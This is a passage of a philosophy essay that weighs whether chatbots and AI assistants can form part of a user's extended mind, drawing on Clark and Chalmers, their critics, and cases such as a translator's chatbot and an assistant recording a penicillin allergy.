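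| Trust | Whether the user takes the information to be true | High, without reflection | High for genders, low for contract law |
| Procedural transparency | How little attention it takes to operate the tool | High | High after practice |
| Informational transparency | How easily the user understands what the tool presents | High | High |
| Individualisation | How far the tool is tailored to the user | Very high, since he wrote it all | Moderate: her glossary, but a shared model |
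| Transformation | How far using the tool has changed the user's own abilities | Probably little | Possibly a lot, if she no longer learns genders |

The chatbot does better than the notebook on information flow, and Heersmink regards cyclical exchange as a much denser form of integration than writing something down and reading it later. The notebook does better on trust and individualisation. Heersmink doesn't rank the dimensions by importance or offer them as necessary and sufficient conditions, so there is no correct way to add up the scores. He thinks there is a grey area between tools that merely support thinking and tools that are part of it, and the translator seems to be in it.

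Two of the scores mean something different for a generative tool. Heersmink's example of cyclical exchange is writing an academic paper, in which an outline prompts details and the details prompt changes to the outline. Everything on the page comes from the writer. The translator's drafts go through similar cycles, but at each turn the chatbot adds phrases she has never seen. The other score, informational transparency, measures only how easily she understands a sentence, and a false sentence in good German is as easy to understand as a true one.

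Trust also changes when a tool generates instead of storing. Heersmink says that we trust our own lists partly because we believe nobody has tampered with them, and he describes an Australian television commercial in which a child alters the shopping list on a parent's phone. An assistant that writes its own notes about its user could always alter them in the same way.

### Outsourcing, learning and extending

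*AI Extenders*, a 2019 paper that predates the wide use of chatbots, also takes translation as its main example. Hernández-Orallo and Vold distinguish three ways of using the same software. Someone can have it translate a whole novel, which is outsourcing. Someone can study the result and learn to translate better, after which they no longer need the software. Or a person who knows a little of both languages can work with the software, letting it translate the easy sentences and correcting those that make no sense. They call this last use extension and say that the person and the software together can translate much better than either could alone.

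They define a cognitive extender as an external physical or virtual element that is coupled to someone so as to "enable, aid, enhance, or improve cognition". All of its benefit, or more than all, disappears when the element is gone. "More than all" covers people whose own skills have declined in the meantime. If the translator has forgotten noun genders she once knew, losing the chatbot would leave her worse off than before she started using it.

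The removal test helps separate extension from learning, but it can't establish that anything is part of a mind. A desk lamp also passes, since its benefit to reading ends when it goes out. The word "coupled" excludes the lamp, because Hernández-Orallo and Vold explain it in terms of close interaction and the user's control. They consider the tool's lack of autonomy crucial, because an autonomous system would be a collaborator. Yet they also expect extenders to learn about their users and adjust to them. Their example is software that notices which word or intonation a person tends to use before making a compelling argument, then suggests it to elicit more such arguments. Such software takes the initiative even though it doesn't act alone.

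### Midtended cognition

Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo (2025) open *Generative Midtended Cognition and Artificial Intelligence* with a conference speaker who is trying to say that the philosopher Gilles Deleuze is inspiring but can't find the word for what is wrong with his writing. A colleague offers "abstruse", and the speaker accepts it and finishes the sentence. They then imagine that software supplies the word instead. The speaker already held the opinion and recognises "abstruse" as the right word for it, but did not produce the word.

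Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo use the term midtended cognition for cases where a generative system's interventions become constitutive of a person's intentional production of something, such as a sentence or a drawing, while the person "keeps some sense of agency or authorship" over it. The name reflects its position between what a person intends from within and what extends into the environment. Barandiaran and Almendros introduced the term in *Transforming Agency* (2024), where they argue that a language model is not an autonomous agent, in part because it does not generate its own goals, and call it a "library-that-talks". That is why Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo do not simply treat the software as another colleague.

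Most chatbot use does not qualify as midtended cognition. Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo rank cases by depth, which depends on the size of the pieces that person and system exchange. They class exchanges of finished products or whole paragraphs, at the shallow end, as conversation. Midtended cognition begins with smaller pieces, such as single words or notes, and the deepest cases are implants that work directly with the brain. Jazz musicians improvising together reach the middle depth without AI. A second scale, width, measures how much context the system uses, from the last word typed to everything the user has ever written or read. When Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo gave ChatGPT the unfinished sentence about Deleuze, it continued with "dense and abstract for some readers". They suggest that a version tuned to the speaker's own writing could have produced "abstruse".

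Their most useful point for assessing AI tools concerns transparency, or how little a user notices a tool. With older tools, it was reasonable to treat greater transparency as better integration, because all the purposeful contributions came from the user. A potter doesn't notice the clay as a separate participant, and only the potter has plans for the pot. A generative system is like clay that starts to shape itself by anticipating the potter's hands. Pérez-Verdugo's earlier example is a smart racket that adjusts the player's strokes. The player may feel at one with the racket even though it is making some of the decisions. Such a racket would get the highest rating for procedural transparency on Heersmink's dimensions, so a smooth experience is weak evidence that the thinking is the user's own.

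The definition requires the system's contributions to be "constitutive" of what the person does but doesn't show that they are. A defender of the embedded view would say they only cause it. The sense of authorship is also an unreliable guide because, as Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo acknowledge, people may adopt a suggestion out of laziness or fear that their own standards are lower than the machine's. They do establish that a person can lose track of who contributed what in a kind of exchange that is finer-grained than conversation.

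### Gradual Cognitive Externalization

Another account sets the bar for AI much higher. In early 2026 developers began to publish "skills", files that give an AI agent a colleague's way of writing or a supervisor's way of mentoring. Zhao (2026), in *Gradual Cognitive Externalization*, sees this as the start of a process in which software that models a person's thinking becomes part of it. Zhao sets three criteria:

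1. Bidirectional adaptation: the system learns how this particular user makes decisions, and the user's thinking comes to depend on this particular system. Zhao suggests that this should last at least six months.
2. Functional equivalence: the system's output is indistinguishable from the user's, it handles new situations about as consistently as the user does, and its internal representations match the structure of what it models, such as which options the user finds similar.
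3. Causal coupling: deliberately changing the state of the system would change the probabilities of what the user thinks or does next, in ways specific to that user.

Zhao makes functional equivalence measurable. The system's score on a task must be at least (1 − δ) times the person's, where δ is a tolerance that reflects how much people vary. If people predict their own scheduling decisions for the next day with 75 per cent accuracy, and δ is 8 per cent, the system must be at least 69 per cent accurate (0.92 × 75).

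By these standards Otto's notebook is not part of his mind. Zhao puts it at level 0 of a five-level scale, as "storage only", and autocomplete at level 1, and counts both as mere tools. Zhao calls a system that memorises without generalising "a record, not a cognitive extension". This is surprising, because the theory names the extended mind thesis as one of its foundations. Zhao is confident only about active resources, which reverses the position of Clark and Chalmers, who were confident about the notebook and doubtful about more active resources.

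However, the scale doesn't quite fit the criteria. All three criteria are supposed to be necessary, but Zhao says systems such as the coding assistant Copilot become part of the user at level 2, while functional equivalence is reached only at level 3. The second criterion also conflicts with complementarity, because it requires the software to reproduce what the user already does. The translator values her chatbot for phrases she would not have found, and those phrases would make its output different from hers.

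Zhao takes most seriously the objection that an accurate model of a thing is not the thing itself, just as a good weather model contains no weather. Zhao replies that a weather model stands outside the atmosphere, while an AI system in a constant feedback loop with its user is inside the process it models. On this view, anyone who still denies that the system is part of the user's thinking must name an observable property that it lacks. But being inside the loop is not enough to make a model part of what it models. A forecast that persuaded farmers to burn their fields would affect the atmosphere it described, but it would still not be weather. Zhao does say what would refute the theory, such as a coupled system that matched a user on familiar tasks but failed on closely related ones that the user finds easy.

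### Hybrid thinking and its centre

In *Extending Minds with Generative AI*, Clark argues that it is human nature to build hybrid thinking systems, and suggests that recognising this should change how we see both the threats and the promises of AI. His case does not depend on software resembling its user. It works well against the idea that AI is invading a previously self-sufficient human mind. If people have long thought with whatever was at hand, their minds were not self-sufficient before AI.

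It is a weaker reason to count any particular chatbot as part of a mind, since a defender of the embedded view could accept it. A natural partnership is also not necessarily a good one. *4E cognition and the coevolution of human–AI interaction* (Noller, 2025) describes several warnings about this, including the philosopher Jan Slaby's idea of "mind invasion", in which surrounding technologies shape people's feelings and actions from outside, often against their earlier inclinations. A tool can be as closely integrated into someone's thinking when it serves its maker's interests as when it serves the user's.

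*Extended Cognition and the Internet* quotes Clark as holding that thinking can extend into the environment while the organism, and especially its brain, remains "the core and currently the most active element" of the hybrid system. In *Extending the predictive mind*, Clark tries to explain such systems through the brain's ability to choose actions by predicting their results. On this account, Otto opens his notebook because his brain predicts that doing so will help. The word "currently" allows that the brain may not always be the most active element, and a tool that composes sentences and offers them unasked is a good candidate to take over that role.

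### What Digital Andy shows

Who does the recruiting decided the case of Digital Andy, in which the candidate for extension was the language model, not a human user. An application between the user and the model converts the user's question into a list of 1,536 numbers that represent its meaning, finds the passages in the database whose numbers are closest, and passes them to the model with the question.

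Smart and colleagues tested it with 20 questions about Clark's work. Without the database, and with only the standard instruction to be a helpful assistant, the model answered "Who is Otto?" with a remark about the Germanic origins of the name. With the database, it identified him as the man in the thought experiment. Surprisingly, it also identified Otto correctly without the database when told to impersonate Clark, and some of its other answers were nearly as good as Digital Andy's.

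The model's parameters therefore already held much of what the database was meant to supply, which Smart and colleagues call the redundancy problem. Otto, by contrast, needs his notebook because he can't recall the address. Smart and colleagues answer with a version of the story in which Inga, whose memory is fine, also keeps a notebook and uses it to find the museum. Her use of the notebook doesn't seem any different from Otto's just because she could have remembered the address. Similarly, someone who multiplies 777 by 999 on paper might have managed it mentally, but that doesn't change what happens on the paper. Redundancy matters only if the system doesn't use what it retrieves. Digital Andy apparently did use it, since its answers differed from those of the model alone and occasionally mentioned the retrieved information despite an instruction not to.

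The agency problem proved more serious. Otto decides to open his notebook, but the language model in Digital Andy doesn't decide to search the database. The application receives the question, searches the database, calls the model and collects the reply. The model could therefore just as well be part of the application's extended system as the application part of the model's. Smart and colleagues asked Digital Andy about a case in which a man called George looks things up for Otto, and its answer suggested that Otto's mind could still be extended. They accept this if George acts at Otto's request or watches Otto to anticipate his needs, but they doubt that the application is related to the model in either way. Their verdict is therefore negative, though they call the matter unclear. They add in a footnote that the verdict is the lead author's view and that the three of them disagree about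 how much the agency problem matters.

The verdict applies to that design, not to language models in general. In active retrieval, the model estimates whether it can answer well from its parameters and consults the store only if it can't. Smart and colleagues think this deals with both problems, and note that ChatGPT already searched the web without an explicit instruction.

### When the tool speaks first

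Both problems look different when the subject is a person, and redundancy turns out to be a minor one. Suppose the woman on her way to 51st Street had been to the museum years ago and could have recalled the address with a little effort. By the reasoning about Inga's notebook, the chatbot can still be part of how she finds her way, provided that she relies on its answer. Her own memory is still useful because it might help her notice a wrong address, whereas Otto has no memory to check his notebook against. In the finer-grained exchanges that Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo describe, however, it may be impossible to say whether a person drew on her own memory or the tool. A speaker who accepts the suggestion "abstruse" can't easily tell whether she was about to think of the word herself.

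The agency problem is harder for people to escape, because many AI tools make suggestions without being asked. Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo imagine a diner hesitating over the wine when a voice from a pair of AI glasses whispers the name of a suitable white. The glasses have data on the diner's tastes and what everyone is eating, and the wine's producer has paid for the recommendation. The diner didn't trigger the suggestion, just as the language model in Digital Andy didn't trigger the search, so the same reasoning seems to exclude the glasses from the diner's mind.

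That would be too strict, since people also remember things without trying. Inga may pass a poster and remember "53rd Street" without any effort, and nobody would say the memory isn't hers. The example of George suggests a better test. An unrequested suggestion can belong to a person's thinking if the tool offers it because of what that person needs, as George would by watching Otto. A reminder about penicillin when the man asks about an antibiotic passes this test. The paid wine suggestion passes only in part, because the producer's money determined which of the wines suited to the diner's tastes were mentioned, and the diner couldn't tell this from the experience.

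Where the process begins and ends also matters. Every step in Digital Andy began and ended with the application. A writer who asks for a paragraph and then rewrites it both starts and finishes the process. The diner only finishes it, but can still refuse the wine. A warehouse worker who follows instructions from a headset all day, with no say in what comes next, may do neither. *Extended Cognition and the Internet* discusses whether a machine's processing could extend into people, and the worker might fit that idea better than Clark's case of Otto.

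A tool that selects when to present information can mislead its user by leaving something out, even if everything it says is true. If Otto doesn't open his notebook, he knows that he hasn't looked. The man with the allergy, however, may come to rely on his assistant to mention penicillin whenever it matters, and then he will take the lack of a warning to mean that the prescription is safe.

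## Objections to counting the tool as part of the mind

A critic of the extended mind thesis can accept that the man with the penicillin allergy relies heavily on his assistant but deny that the assistant is part of his mind. The critic will argue that the man's thinking may depend on the software without including it.

### Coupling and constitution

In *Defending the Bounds of Cognition*, Adams and Aizawa accuse Clark of the "coupling-constitution fallacy", which is to conclude that an object is part of a thinker's cognitive apparatus because it is coupled to the thinker. They illustrate the fallacy with a joke in which a pencil thinks that 2 + 2 = 4 because it is coupled to a mathematician. The same inference fails in anatomy, since the nerve cells that make a muscle contract are not part of the muscle. Someone could also carry a rock everywhere, use it constantly and trust it implicitly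 without the rock becoming part of that person's memory.

Clark answered in *Coupling, Constitution, and the Cognitive Kind* with a joke of the same form: Why did the neuron think there was a spiral pattern? Because it was coupled to the monkey. The joke is just as absurd, yet a neuron in the monkey's visual system is part of what the monkey thinks with. No part of a thinker thinks by itself, so we can't exclude the pencil because pencils don't think. Clark says that he and Chalmers used coupling only to decide whether a thing belongs to a larger cognitive system, and never supposed that every kind of coupling would qualify. The rock is a weak objection to that claim, since it holds no information for its owner to retrieve.

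The philosopher William Ramsey, reviewing a 2010 collection that contains this exchange, thinks Clark's reply is uncharitable, because Adams and Aizawa's point is that integration with a brain is not enough. He applies the parity principle to digestion. If humans had evolved with a blender in the gut, we would count its blending as part of digestion, but no one concludes from this that the blender on the kitchen counter is part of their digestive system. A functionalist could answer that digestion depends partly on where it happens, while belief depends only on what a state does, but that answer will persuade only people who are already functionalists.

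For AI tools, the objection is strongest when the case for extension depends on complementarity. Someone who defends the notebook by parity can reply that it does the same job as Inga's memory, so excluding it would be prejudice. Someone who drops parity and appeals to close two-way interaction can't make that reply. Ramsey points out that he interacts closely with an axe when he chops wood, yet the axe doesn't become part of him. Similarly, when a writer trades paragraphs with a chatbot all afternoon, their exchange may be the best reason for counting the chatbot as part of her thinking, but Adams and Aizawa say that this kind of interaction is not enough.

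### The mark of the cognitive

Adams and Aizawa think that a process is cognitive because of its own nature, and that anyone who argues for an extended mind must explain what that nature is, which they call the "mark of the cognitive". They admit that psychology has no established account of it. They propose that cognition consists of certain kinds of causal process that involve non-derived content.

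Content is what a symbol or a thought is about. A white flag means surrender because people have agreed that it does, so its content is derived. Thoughts don't seem to get their content this way, because people would have to pick out a particular state of someone's brain and agree on what it stands for, which nobody can do. The words in Otto's notebook, like the flag, get their meaning from convention, in this case the conventions of English, so on this proposal nothing cognitive goes on in the notebook.

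Clark doubts that the distinction is clear, but he argues that even if it is, the notebook can still be part of Otto's mind. He imagines Martians who store pictures of printed pages in their heads and read them later. He thinks we would count these pictures as part of the Martian mind, although they contain only conventional symbols. When Otto reads his notebook, his brain supplies whatever non-derived content the process needs. Clark also points out that a requirement on a whole system need not apply to each part. If a mind had to be capable of consciousness, it wouldn't follow that every part of it had to be conscious.

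Language models complicate the argument about content. Their answers and saved notes are text, so these have derived content, as Otto's entries do. But a model produces its answers by computing with long lists of numbers, and nobody agreed on what those numbers should stand for. Researchers have to investigate what, if anything, they mean, much as neuroscientists do with brains. So by Adams and Aizawa's own reasoning, any meaning these numbers have does not come from convention.

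Adams and Aizawa would find it hard to reply that a model derives everything from text, whose meaning is conventional, because of how they answered Clark. He had objected that people can reason with a mental image of overlapping circles, in which the overlap stands for shared members only by convention. They answered that the convention is part of the image's history and doesn't constitute its meaning, just as the invention of the car is only part of the history of anyone's mental picture of a car. A defender of language models can say the same about the conventions in training text.

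A model's internal states may not be about anything. Adams and Aizawa suppose that a thought about a tree gets its content by meeting some natural condition, such as depending on trees in the right way, and a model trained on text has processed only sentences about trees. Philosophers have no agreed theory that would settle whether the model's states have content. Even a theory that showed they do might not much help the case for counting the model as part of the user's mind, because a system whose states had meaning of their own would look more like a second thinker than like part of the user.

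Adams and Aizawa also argue that brains work on different principles from tools. For example, people recall the first and last items on a list better than the rest, and nothing similar is true of notebooks. They add that brains can process language, recognise faces and drive cars, while phones, DVD players and personal computers can't. Software can now do all three, which weakens this evidence, although software might match the brain's abilities and still work differently. Clark expects the processes inside the head to differ from each other as much as they differ from those outside it. He thinks a subject can be worth studying without being unified, as home audio is for people who want better sound.

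Both sides agree that minds could extend beyond the head. Clark says the 1998 paper claimed only that they would in easily imaginable circumstances, with no great leap in technology. *Andy Clark on intrinsic content and extended cognition* replies that this is a familiar consequence of functionalism, not the radical claim in dispute. Showing that extension is possible won't settle the dispute over chatbots, which is about real people and software they already use.

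### The embedded view

Rupert (2004), in *Challenges to the Hypothesis of Extended Cognition*, defends the embedded view, the main alternative to the extended mind. He accepts that people rely on outside props, often in ways psychologists didn't expect. He describes a man who wants to speak to his best friend, the only other person in the room. The man can glance around for signs of life and turn towards whatever moves, rather than keep a detailed image of her in mind and search the room for a match. Relying on the room saves his brain a good deal of work, and a psychologist who ignored the room would misunderstand what his brain was doing, but this doesn't make the room part of his mind. Similarly, Rupert says, no one can fully understand Germany's invasion of Poland without knowing about the German economy in the 1920s, but the economy was not part of the invasion.

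If both views explain the same behaviour, Rupert thinks we should prefer the embedded view because it requires less revision of what we already believe. Clark claimed that his own view was simpler when he answered the "Otto 2-step". But when the woman asks her chatbot where the museum is, reads "51st Street" and sets off, the embedded view also has a simple explanation, which is that she read a false address and believed it.

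Rupert also argues that psychology gains nothing by treating inner and outer memory as one kind of thing. To follow a conversation, people have to keep track of what everyone has said. Someone who tried to do this by taking notes and flipping back through them would ruin the conversation, and a theory that ignored the difference between memory and notes couldn't explain why. But Rupert's example depends on how slow paper is. Software that listened to the conversation and displayed the relevant earlier remark at the right moment would be far less disruptive, so this particular difference is shrinking.

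The philosopher Michael Wheeler has proposed a test for whether the remaining differences matter. According to Ramsey, Wheeler would ask whether we would still call something memory if it lost the feature in question. For example, people remember words better when they have had to come up with the words themselves, and notebooks show no such effect. If brain damage removed this effect from someone's memory, we would still call it memory, so its absence doesn't count against treating a notebook as memory. Ramsey doubts that the test will always settle disputes, because people may disagree about the imagined case too.

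He takes more seriously Rupert's worry that the thesis only changes the labels. A psychologist who studies the translator needs to know which noun genders she can recall without her chatbot, regardless of whether the chatbot is a tool she uses or a non-biological part of her mind. This worry weakens the case for adopting the thesis, but it suggests that much research on people and AI can go ahead without deciding whether the thesis is right.

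### Beliefs about every phone number

The thesis may also imply that people have far more beliefs than they do. In Rupert's example, Otto can telephone a directory assistance operator who is always available and easy to reach, and he accepts whatever number he hears. If regular use, easy access and automatic endorsement were enough for belief, Otto would already have a belief about the phone number of every listed person, which Rupert calls absurd. Requiring that Otto had endorsed the information in the past would avoid this result, since he has never considered most of these numbers.

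But Rupert thinks that requiring conscious endorsement creates a problem for defenders of the thesis, because endorsement takes place inside the person. If nothing outside counts as a belief until it has passed through the person's consciousness, the inner part of the system has special authority, and it is natural to describe the rest as something the inner part uses. The philosopher William Lycan suggested to Rupert that it might be enough for the person to have caused the record to exist. Rupert replied that someone can create an enormous database with a single keystroke, for instance by running a program that gathers material from the Internet to suit them. This was an odd possibility when Rupert mentioned it in a footnote in 2004, but it now happens when a user asks an AI tool for a report.

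Clark's reason for excluding mobile Google protects the thesis only while people are suspicious of what they find online. A user who trusted every website she visited would, by the first three conditions, come close to believing all of them, including pages she had not yet opened. A trusted chatbot makes the problem worse because it can produce an answer to almost any question. The model that Kalai and colleagues tested gave three different birthdays for the same person. If being ready to accept a chatbot's answer were enough for belief, a user who trusted that model would have believed in all three birthdays before asking.

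The philosopher Terry Dartnall raised a related difficulty with Clark. Suppose someone has a chip in his head that gives him access to a treatise on nuclear physics. He doesn't know nuclear physics as a result, and he might not even be able to read the language the treatise is written in. Clark replies that people can memorize a Latin text without understanding it, and that we still count this as some kind of knowledge. That seems right, but someone who recites the Latin knows how the text goes and needn't believe anything it states, so the example supports extended memory better than extended belief.

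A more promising answer is to set stricter conditions for belief. Wikforss argues that the role belief plays in everyday psychology is much harder to fill than the trust-and-glue conditions suggest, and that we can use this role to separate what belongs to a person's beliefs from what doesn't. One plausible condition is that beliefs combine with one another. If Inga hears that the police have closed 53rd Street, she will probably realise that the museum is hard to reach, without setting out to consider the question. The numbers held by directory assistance don't combine with Otto's beliefs until he calls, and most of the answers a chatbot could give don't combine with a user's beliefs until the user asks. An assistant that connects a saved allergy with a new prescription comes closer to meeting this condition, closer even than Otto's notebook, which can't connect one entry with another.

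*The Extended Mind Thesis*, an annotated bibliography by Kiverstein, Farina and Clark, summarises Mark Sprevak's argument that extended functionalism may count so much as cognition that it undermines functionalism altogether. Someone who accepts that argument can no longer use functionalism to argue that the notebook's entries are beliefs.

### A mind made only of present thoughts

Gertler, in *The Narrow Mind*, agrees that Otto's notebook does the same job as his standing beliefs, and she concedes that if those beliefs are part of his mind, the notebook is too. But she thinks the consequences of counting the notebook as part of his mind are so implausible that we should give up the assumption that standing beliefs are, strictly speaking, mental.

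One of Gertler's cases concerns Elsa, whose thoughts come from a demon. The demon is always there, Elsa doesn't have to decode its messages, and she can't help accepting what it makes her think. She once gave it free rein over her beliefs, having mistaken it for a virtuous creature, so the case arguably meets even the condition of past endorsement. By Clark and Chalmers's conditions, the demon is then part of Elsa's mind. But if Elsa reads Descartes and wonders whether something outside her is controlling her thoughts, she seems to be wondering about this demon, which does seem to be outside her.

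In another case, which closely resembles an AI agent, Otto programs a robot with the contents of his notebook. If standing beliefs can cause behaviour without first becoming conscious thoughts, then what the robot does because of that information seems to be Otto's own behaviour. By the same reasoning, a traveller whose agent books flights overnight would himself be booking them while asleep. Gertler avoids this result by holding that the notebook affects Otto's behaviour only through his conscious thoughts.

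Her published version, *Overextending the mind?* (2007), concludes that the mind consists only of occurrent attitudes and experiences. Clark and Chalmers had foreseen this position and called it extreme, though perhaps the most consistent way to deny that Otto has his belief. They objected that it would reduce the self to "a mere bundle of occurrent states" with little to hold it together over time. Gertler replies that a person's conscious states could belong together because one continuing organism produces them, just as cars belong together because they come from the same factory, even though the factory is not a car.

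Gertler's view is coherent, but it is an odd objection to AI in particular, because it excludes the chatbot from the woman's mind by excluding nearly everything Inga remembers from hers. On this view, Inga strictly speaking has no belief about the museum while she is asleep. Anyone who rejects that conclusion has to explain what distinguishes Inga's memory from the notebook, and Gertler has conceded that their roles are alike. *Two versions of the extended mind thesis* separates a claim about where the physical basis of the mind can be from a claim about the nature of standing states. Gertler's argument is about standing states, so it doesn't show that a conscious thought could never have part of its physical basis outside the head.

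### A tool that answers back

None of these objections was written with AI in mind, and chatbots raise some difficulties that notebooks don't. The woman can ask her chatbot whether it is sure about 51st Street and get a reply, which Otto can't do with his notebook. Philosophers use the word "testimony" for what we learn from other people's statements. If the chatbot's answer is testimony, or something very like it, she acquired her belief about 51st Street by accepting the answer and had no belief about it before then.

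Clark and Chalmers can't exclude a chatbot from the user's mind just because it talks, since they allow other people to be part of a mind. Besides the close couple and the waiter, they mention a secretary, an accountant and a collaborator. They treat "a high degree of trust, reliance, and accessibility" as central, and they say that language is the main connection between the people in these cases.

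However, their examples all involve information about the person's own life, though they don't remark on this. The waiter remembers his customer's favourite meals. An accountant might hold a client's beliefs about the client's own finances, but it would be strange to credit the client with everything the accountant knows about tax law. If we take the examples as a guide, the assistant that remembers a penicillin allergy is like the secretary. The chatbot that tells the woman where the museum is is more like a well-informed stranger, even if she asks it about nearly everything. This fits well with Osler's suggestion that a chatbot can be an instrument and a quasi-Other in the same conversation, since one conversation can contain both kinds of answer.

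If the tool's output is read as testimony, it is also unclear who would be testifying. *Where is the Mind?* (2026) considers whether an AI model could house one mind or several, perhaps corresponding to stable personas that reappear across conversations. It suggests that if the personas have no natural boundaries, the model produces only "a flux of fleeting simulations". A user can still treat such output as a statement and be misled by it, but no lasting speaker would stand behind it the way a friend stands behind a recommendation.

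### A tool that someone else owns

One objection is that a chatbot can't be part of anyone's mind because another party controls it so thoroughly. Unlike Inga's memory, which nobody owns, the chatbot belongs to a company that can alter, restrict or withdraw it.

Ownership alone can't support that conclusion, since Otto's notebook would serve him just as well if he rented it. Control is a better basis for it. Keith Butler made a similar objection to Clark and Chalmers, arguing that control over what a person does lies inside the head. Clark replied that if only the part with the final say counted, the mind might shrink to the frontal lobes. Inga's long-term memory, too, supplies information to whatever makes her decisions rather than making them itself.

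According to Clark, if Otto came to suspect that someone had been altering his notebook and became cautious about it, the notebook would stop being part of his cognitive system at that point, even if he was mistaken. This is because its status depends on how Otto treats it. Clark thinks people's ordinary precautions are a fairly good guide to how secure a source needs to be.

If a tool must have its user's trust to count as part of the mind, then a company can uncomfortably preserve its chatbot's status by hiding a decline in quality. Suppose two companies make their chatbots less accurate overnight. One announces the change, so its users become wary and its chatbot no longer counts as part of their minds, while the other conceals the change and its chatbot still counts. Clark could accept this result, since people also go on trusting memories that have deteriorated without their noticing.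 But his confidence in ordinary precautions suits a notebook that stays in Otto's pocket better than software that changes without warning.

A company's control over an AI tool may be better understood as a reason to protect users than as a reason to deny that the tool is part of them. Clark and Chalmers suggest that interfering with someone's surroundings could sometimes matter morally as much as interfering with the person. If so, a company that deletes a user's saved notes might be closer to injuring the user than to withdrawing a service. Even if the tool is only scaffolding, the company still owes users the justification that *The Epistemic Politics of AI Anthropomorphism* calls for. The paper also points out that users are often better placed than the company to show whether their use was productive or had become a harmful dependence.

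### One model and millions of users

A popular chatbot runs on the same parameters for everyone. If those parameters are part of the woman's mind, they are part of millions of other minds too.

Gertler had already described a small version of this problem. In Gertler's example, Otto has a twin, Ingo, who also has Alzheimer's disease, and the two share a notebook and trust each other's entries. Two New Yorkers who both believe that the museum is on 53rd Street have separate beliefs with the same content, but on Clark and Chalmers's view, Otto and Ingo have literally the same belief, because both rely on the same written entry. Gertler says that any number of people could share the notebook, and objects that nobody would then have privileged access to their own beliefs, because each could look up the others' just as easily.

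Clark discusses the general worry about shared access in *Memento's Revenge*. He imagines that scientists find a way to let someone else tap into his memories, and asks why this would make them any less his. He also considers a person with multiple personalities, two of whom have equal access to the same childhood memories. It may just be an accident of how brains work that only one person can usually consult a memory. If so, sharing a memory is strange but possible, and the same principle applies when more people share it, even though that is stranger still.

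A better answer for AI is that users share the model's parameters but not their conversations or saved notes. *Where is the Mind?* imagines two users who tell the same model incompatible things about an event that happened after the model's training ended. This is a puzzle for anyone who thinks the model is a single mind, since that mind might believe both stories. The users' own beliefs raise no such puzzle, because each story is in a separate conversation, and an ordinary conversation doesn't alter the shared parameters. The man's allergy is likewise recorded only in his own notes. The parameters help turn that note into a warning, so they could be part of how millions of people remember without containing any of those people's beliefs.

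Clark seems to expect the personalised parts of AI tools to matter most. In an interview that Downes quoted in 2025, he predicted that people would routinely extend their minds with "more personalized A.I.", provided the outside information was properly integrated with the knowledge in their brains. Personalisation would make the shared-model objection less serious, but it would also give the company control over much more of what its users rely on.

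### Errors on the embedded view

The dispute matters most for errors that a person has not yet encountered. Suppose the assistant has wrongly recorded that the man is allergic to aspirin. Only the extended mind thesis proper, the claim about beliefs, allows us to say that he already has a false belief about aspirin before he reads the note, or that someone who corrected the note overnight would change what he believed while he slept. On the embedded view, the note is wrong, but he has no false belief until he reads it.

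The weaker claim, extended cognition, affects whether a mistake made during a task counts as a fault in the user's thinking. If the translator's chatbot is part of how she composes a sentence, a mistranslation it introduces is a fault in her thinking, but if it is a tool, she may have reasoned well from faulty material.

Many other claims about AI errors hold whether or not the tool is part of the user's mind. A person who reads a false answer and accepts it has a false belief, and may keep it in memory long after closing the chatbot. A conversation can strengthen a mistaken idea on either view, because it only has to influence what the person thinks. Experiments that count how often people accept wrong answers don't depend on which view is right. The man who hears no warning about penicillin and concludes in his own head that his prescription is safe has a belief that Rupert, Gertler, and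 Adams and Aizawa could all agree is his.

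## When a tool's mistake is already the user's belief

Clark and Chalmers imagine a Twin Otto who is just like Otto except that, some time ago, he mistakenly wrote in his notebook that the museum was on 51st Street. The two men are now physical duplicates from the skin inwards, and only their notebooks differ. According to Clark and Chalmers, Otto believes the museum is on 53rd Street and Twin Otto believes it is on 51st, so the belief is "simply not in the head".

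Unlike Putnam's doubles, Otto and Twin Otto behave differently: they set off for different streets. Twin Otto already had his false belief last night, before he opened the notebook this morning, although he had no memory of 51st Street in his head. If that is right, a mistake in an AI tool could also give a person a false belief before they read it.

### The argument from the record's role

Suppose the man with the penicillin allergy lets his assistant file the letters from his clinic. One letter gives 2012 as the year of his last tetanus injection, and the software records it as 2021. He has read neither the letter nor the note, and he doesn't remember the injection. Whenever anyone asks about his health, he looks up the answer in the assistant and repeats what he finds. The extended mind thesis seems to imply that he already believes he had the injection in 2021. The argument runs as follows:

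1. A record that plays the role of a standing belief in someone's life is one of that person's beliefs.
2. A record doesn't have to be true to play that role.
3. Some records in AI tools play that role for their users, even before the users have read them.
4. Some of these unread records are false because the tool made a mistake.
5. Therefore, some users already have false beliefs that consist partly of mistakes they have not yet read.

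The opening premise is the extended mind thesis in its functionalist form, and anyone who holds the embedded view will reject it. People who accept it can still disagree about what belief's functional role includes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists causal relations that functionalists often treat as characteristic of belief. They include a belief's typical causes, such as seeing something or working it out, and its typical effects, such as actions and sincere assertions. The tetanus note will have the right effects, since the man will tell a nurse "2021" and turn down a booster, but he neither saw the date nor worked it out. A philosopher who defines belief only by its effects can count the note as a belief. One who also considers causes might exclude the note but still count Otto's entry, which began with something Otto learned.

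The claim that a record needn't be true is much safer. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science describes a belief as something that typically makes people act in ways that would satisfy their desires if it were true. Twin Otto fits this description, because walking to 51st Street would have taken him to the museum if the museum had been there. Errors undermine this role only when there are many of them. If the man kept noticing his assistant's mistakes, he would stop trusting it, and even its accurate notes would no longer guide his actions.

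The premise about unread records is the one most open to doubt. It is plausible for the tetanus note because the man has no other belief on the matter. It is less plausible for the mistaken note that he is allergic to aspirin. If he has taken aspirin for years, he will probably take a tablet without checking, so the note doesn't guide what he does. The Stanford encyclopedia also mentions that someone who believes a thing is typically disposed to be surprised on finding out that it is false, but this man would be surprised to read that he has the allergy. An unread record is therefore a good candidate for belief only where the user has no view of his own and reliably looks the matter up, as many people do with dates and reference numbers.

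Clark and Chalmers raised puzzles like this without settling them. For example, they asked whether people already believe what is on a page they are about to read, and whether Otto would believe something a tamperer had added to his notebook.

### Answers that don't exist yet

The tetanus note exists before the man reads it, but when the woman asks her chatbot where the museum is, the answer "51st Street" doesn't exist until the model generates it, so there is no record that could serve as her belief.

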